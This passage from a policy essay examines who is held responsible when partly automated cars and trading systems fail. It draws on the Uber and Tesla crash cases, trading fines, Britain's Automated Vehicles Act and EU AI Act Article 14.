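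In 2020, local prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the crime could become a misdemeanour if she completes her probation. Uber quickly settled with the victim's family.

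The same article questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to respond. Vasquez had real control and gave it up to watch a television show, so she fits Elish's definition less well than the Air France pilots do.

The definition fits the rest of the case better. Vasquez could not restore the factory braking or the second person in the car. The managers who could have done so faced no charges. She probably deserved the blame she received, but others deserved blame too.

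The NTSB's slower and more careful inquiry did not shift the criminal blame, although the Therac-25 case might lead one to expect that it would. Prosecutors charged Vasquez about ten months after the NTSB published its list of Uber's failings. One likely reason is that criminal negligence is easier to prove against one person on video than against a company in which several managers each made a questionable decision.

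### A jury divides the fault

Civil juries can divide fault by percentage. A federal jury in Miami did so in August 2025, in what has become the main American test case on liability for partial automation.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

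The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owes 33% of the about $129 million in compensatory damages, or $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

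The plaintiffs said Tesla's Autopilot was defective because it had no limit on the roads where it would work, no camera to monitor the driver and no automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that McGee was misled about its safety, as Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also said no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, which matters because Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the three missing features were not industry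 custom at the time.

That argument is strong for the braking but weaker for the other two features. GM's Super Cruise had used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways since 2017, but it is much less certain that either feature would have prevented this crash. At 100 km/h, the car would have travelled 111 metres before a warning triggered by four seconds of looking away, which would have been too late to do much good. The plaintiffs' better argument is that the features would have changed McGee's habits. A driver whose car had warned him for months whenever he looked down, or whose Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, might have left the phone on the floor, though nobody can prove that McGee would have.

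The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The table shows the cost to Tesla, in millions of dollars, of the main possible outcomes.

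| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages fall to three times compensatory, which Tesla says is Florida's limit | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as compensatory, which Tesla says the Constitution requires | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| The court removes punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
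| The court rules for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla's best chance of reducing the award may be to challenge the punitive damages. The company says a Florida appeals court rejected such damages on nearly identical evidence in *Tesla v. Banner* in 2025.

The Chamber warns that verdicts like this discourage innovation, because manufacturers will leave out safety technology if every addition exposes them to claims that they should have added more. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The Chamber's argument depends on Autopilot being a safety feature, which IIHS evidence doesn't support. Its point about automatic braking is stronger, because a car that also braked for objects outside its lane could stop unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

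The verdict is large, but Tesla can bear it. Spread over the two million cars Tesla recalled in 2023, it comes to about $120 a car, or $21 without the punitive damages. A single verdict of $21 a car gives a company little reason to redesign its driver monitoring, but dozens of such verdicts would.

### Trading penalties and who pays them

When automated trading goes wrong, regulators usually penalize the firm, as they did with Knight, Citigroup and Two Sigma. They did not fine the technician who missed a server at Knight or the trader who typed a dollar amount into the wrong field at Citigroup. The individuals who did face charges, Navinder Sarao and Jian Wu, were accused of deceiving other people.

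The rules explain much of this pattern. Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 place their duties on firms, and each order reaches the exchange in a firm's name, so a regulator can act without first working out which employee was at fault. Prosecutors are also under less pressure to find a culprit because trading errors don't kill anyone. A moral crumple zone could still exist inside a firm, since a trader can lose a bonus or a job without any public record.

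A fine penalises the firm, which can change its controls, but shareholders bear the cost. The managers who left weaknesses in Citigroup's controls unrepaired for four years paid none of its fine, which equalled roughly nine hours of the bank's 2022 revenue.

### What the person on the spot still owes

Lawmakers can leave responsibility with the supervisor, move it to a company, or assign part of it to a named manager. The table compares four arrangements.

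| Arrangement | Who answers for what the system does | What the person on the spot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | The driver, and the manufacturer if the car is defective | Watch the road at all times |
| Authorised British car with a "user-in-charge" | The authorised company | Take over when asked |
| Authorised British car with no user-in-charge | The authorised company for the driving, a licensed operator for overseeing the trip | Nothing, as a passenger |
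| Automated trading in Britain | The firm, and sometimes a senior manager | Follow the firm's controls and the regulator's conduct rules |

The first arrangement is clear because a Level 2 driver is still the driver, so police and courts can apply ordinary traffic law. In principle, it also gives drivers a reason to pay attention. But the driver's duty stays the same however little time the car leaves to intervene. A driver whose car suddenly pulls away from a red light is legally as responsible as someone who drove through it by hand. If drivers were solely liable, the manufacturer would save no money by giving them more warning. Product liability of the kind Tesla faces in Florida partly corrects this, but only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

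### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain plans to settle who is responsible for how self-driving cars drive before they go on sale. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge, who is the person in the car in a position to control it but not doing so, does not commit an offence arising from the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. Under the exceptions in section 48, the user must still respond when the car signals them to take over, and keeps duties unrelated to steering or speed, such as insuring the car.

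Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. If the car can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* sets out.

The Act also limits which cars qualify as self-driving. A car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention", according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. A company therefore can't get approval for a car that depends on an alert human and then blame that human for being inattentive. This is the most direct legal answer to the moral crumple zone in either field, but it doesn't protect drivers of Level 2 cars, which remain outside the scheme.

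Some duties will still be hard to divide. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* imagines a lorry that returns to its depot with mud over a forward-facing sensor. Nobody checks the sensor, and the next morning the lorry leaves and fails to detect another vehicle. The authorised company is responsible for how the lorry drives, but the fleet's manager let it leave with a dirty sensor. Investigators would also have to ask whether the lorry's software should have prevented it from starting.

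Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait for fault to be established. Insurers will need the car's data to find out whether a person or the software was in control. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to this data among the matters the government has yet to settle.

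Most of the 2024 Act's scheme is not yet in force. The government has opened a pilot for driverless cars and aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*. Parliament must first approve ministers' statement of safety principles. The draft holds the cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK expects the consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year. Insurers had expected it in 2026, so the late-2027 target leaves little room for further delay.

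New marketing rules will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027. Companies will then be barred from using words such as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" to promote a car that is not authorised, with penalties of up to two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). Tesla would struggle to sell a Level 2 system in Britain as Full Self-Driving. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) says that a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. A British regulator could act on a misleading advertisement before anyone crashed, whereas the Benavides plaintiffs had to persuade a jury after a crash that McGee was misled.

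### Named managers in British finance

British financial regulation makes senior managers personally responsible alongside the firm. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager only if they show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

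In algorithmic trading, the regime also covers more junior staff. Firms must certify every year that the people who approve trading algorithms, or monitor whether the algorithms still comply with the rules, are fit for the job. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed replacing the certification part of the regime with lighter rules.

The clearest case involving a computer system is that of TSB, an ordinary bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new platform in 2018. Many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the platform's supplier was ready, though he had not caused the fault himself. Unlike Vasquez, whose task other people had designed, Abarca was held responsible for a check that he had the authority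 to order.

Such cases are rare, however. When the FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup in 2024, neither announced a fine for any of its managers.

### How far Article 14 reaches

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, approaches the problem from the design of the system. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. They must enable the people in charge to:

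- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective supervisor, including the power to act and the knowledge to act well. But they set no time limits, so a working stop button that takes longer to reach than the harm takes to occur would satisfy a careless reading. Making supervisors aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, because awareness does not stop their attention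 from fading.

Article 14 does not apply yet, and when it does, it will have little direct effect on cars or trading. Motor vehicles have their own approval law, listed in Section B of the Act's first annex, and Article 2 exempts products in that section from most of the Act, including Article 14. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new technical rules for vehicles. Article 14 can therefore influence future rules for self-driving cars, but a driver could not complain that a manufacturer had broken it. The road traffic entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers only safety components for managing traffic, such as a system that controls a city's signals.

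The EU AI Act's high-risk list doesn't name trading programs. It covers software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, so a bank might have to meet Article 14's human oversight requirements for a program that decides on a €5,000 loan but not for one that trades €5 billion of shares. The list is mainly about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a trading loss doesn't fit well under any of these. RTS 6, the EU standard for algorithmic trading, already requires real-time monitoring and a kill switch, and it is more precise about both than Article 14.

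### Green's objection to oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. They rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments suggest people do badly. They also make a flawed algorithm easier to adopt, because officials can point to the human who will check it. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that human.

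Green wrote about public agencies, such as courts that use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, so applying his argument to cars and trading requires some evidence. The first half of his argument applies well to both. Drivers passed Autopilot's checks and still hit things that had been visible for seconds, and compliance staff at some trading firms knew too little to challenge the developers.

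The second half is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether a company would have released the same system without a human to rely on. The closest evidence is Uber's one-second delay before hard braking, which was meant partly to let the operator take over. Engineers would probably not have accepted that design for an empty car, but the operator's presence made it seem acceptable, as Green would predict.

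Defenders of oversight duties can reply that holding a named person responsible gives a firm a reason to build real controls. A manager who might have to pay a fine will ask hard questions before a launch and want written proof that someone tested the stop switch. This argument is much stronger for senior managers than for drivers or operators. Vasquez had every reason to avoid a fatal crash, but she had no power to hire a second operator. The person who removed the second operator did, and might have decided differently if a rule had named them in advance.

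There is little evidence that naming responsible managers improves controls. When the PRA evaluated its regime in 2020, almost all the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but the PRA supervises those firms, which may have influenced their answers. Citigroup had senior managers with written responsibilities throughout the four years in which it failed to fix its trading controls. Certification can also become a formality. American rules required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's market access controls complied with the law, but the SEC found that the 2012 certificate omitted that statement.

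Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the algorithm. For a Level 2 car, that evidence might be a trial in which ordinary owners drove for several months while researchers counted the hazards they missed. Under his proposal, a named manager could still be held responsible for the quality of the evidence. The process would be slow and would delay some systems that save lives.

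The FCA's reviews of algorithmic trading offer a rough test of the reply to Green. In December 2019, between the reviews of 2018 and 2025, the senior managers' rules began to cover firms that trade with their own money. The later review found better self-assessments, as defenders of named responsibility would expect. But RTS 6 was also new in 2018, and firms may have improved simply because they had time to learn it. Comparing control failures at banks and trading firms between 2016 and 2019, when the senior managers' rules covered only the banks, would help separate these explanations. Regulators hold most of the records such a study would need.
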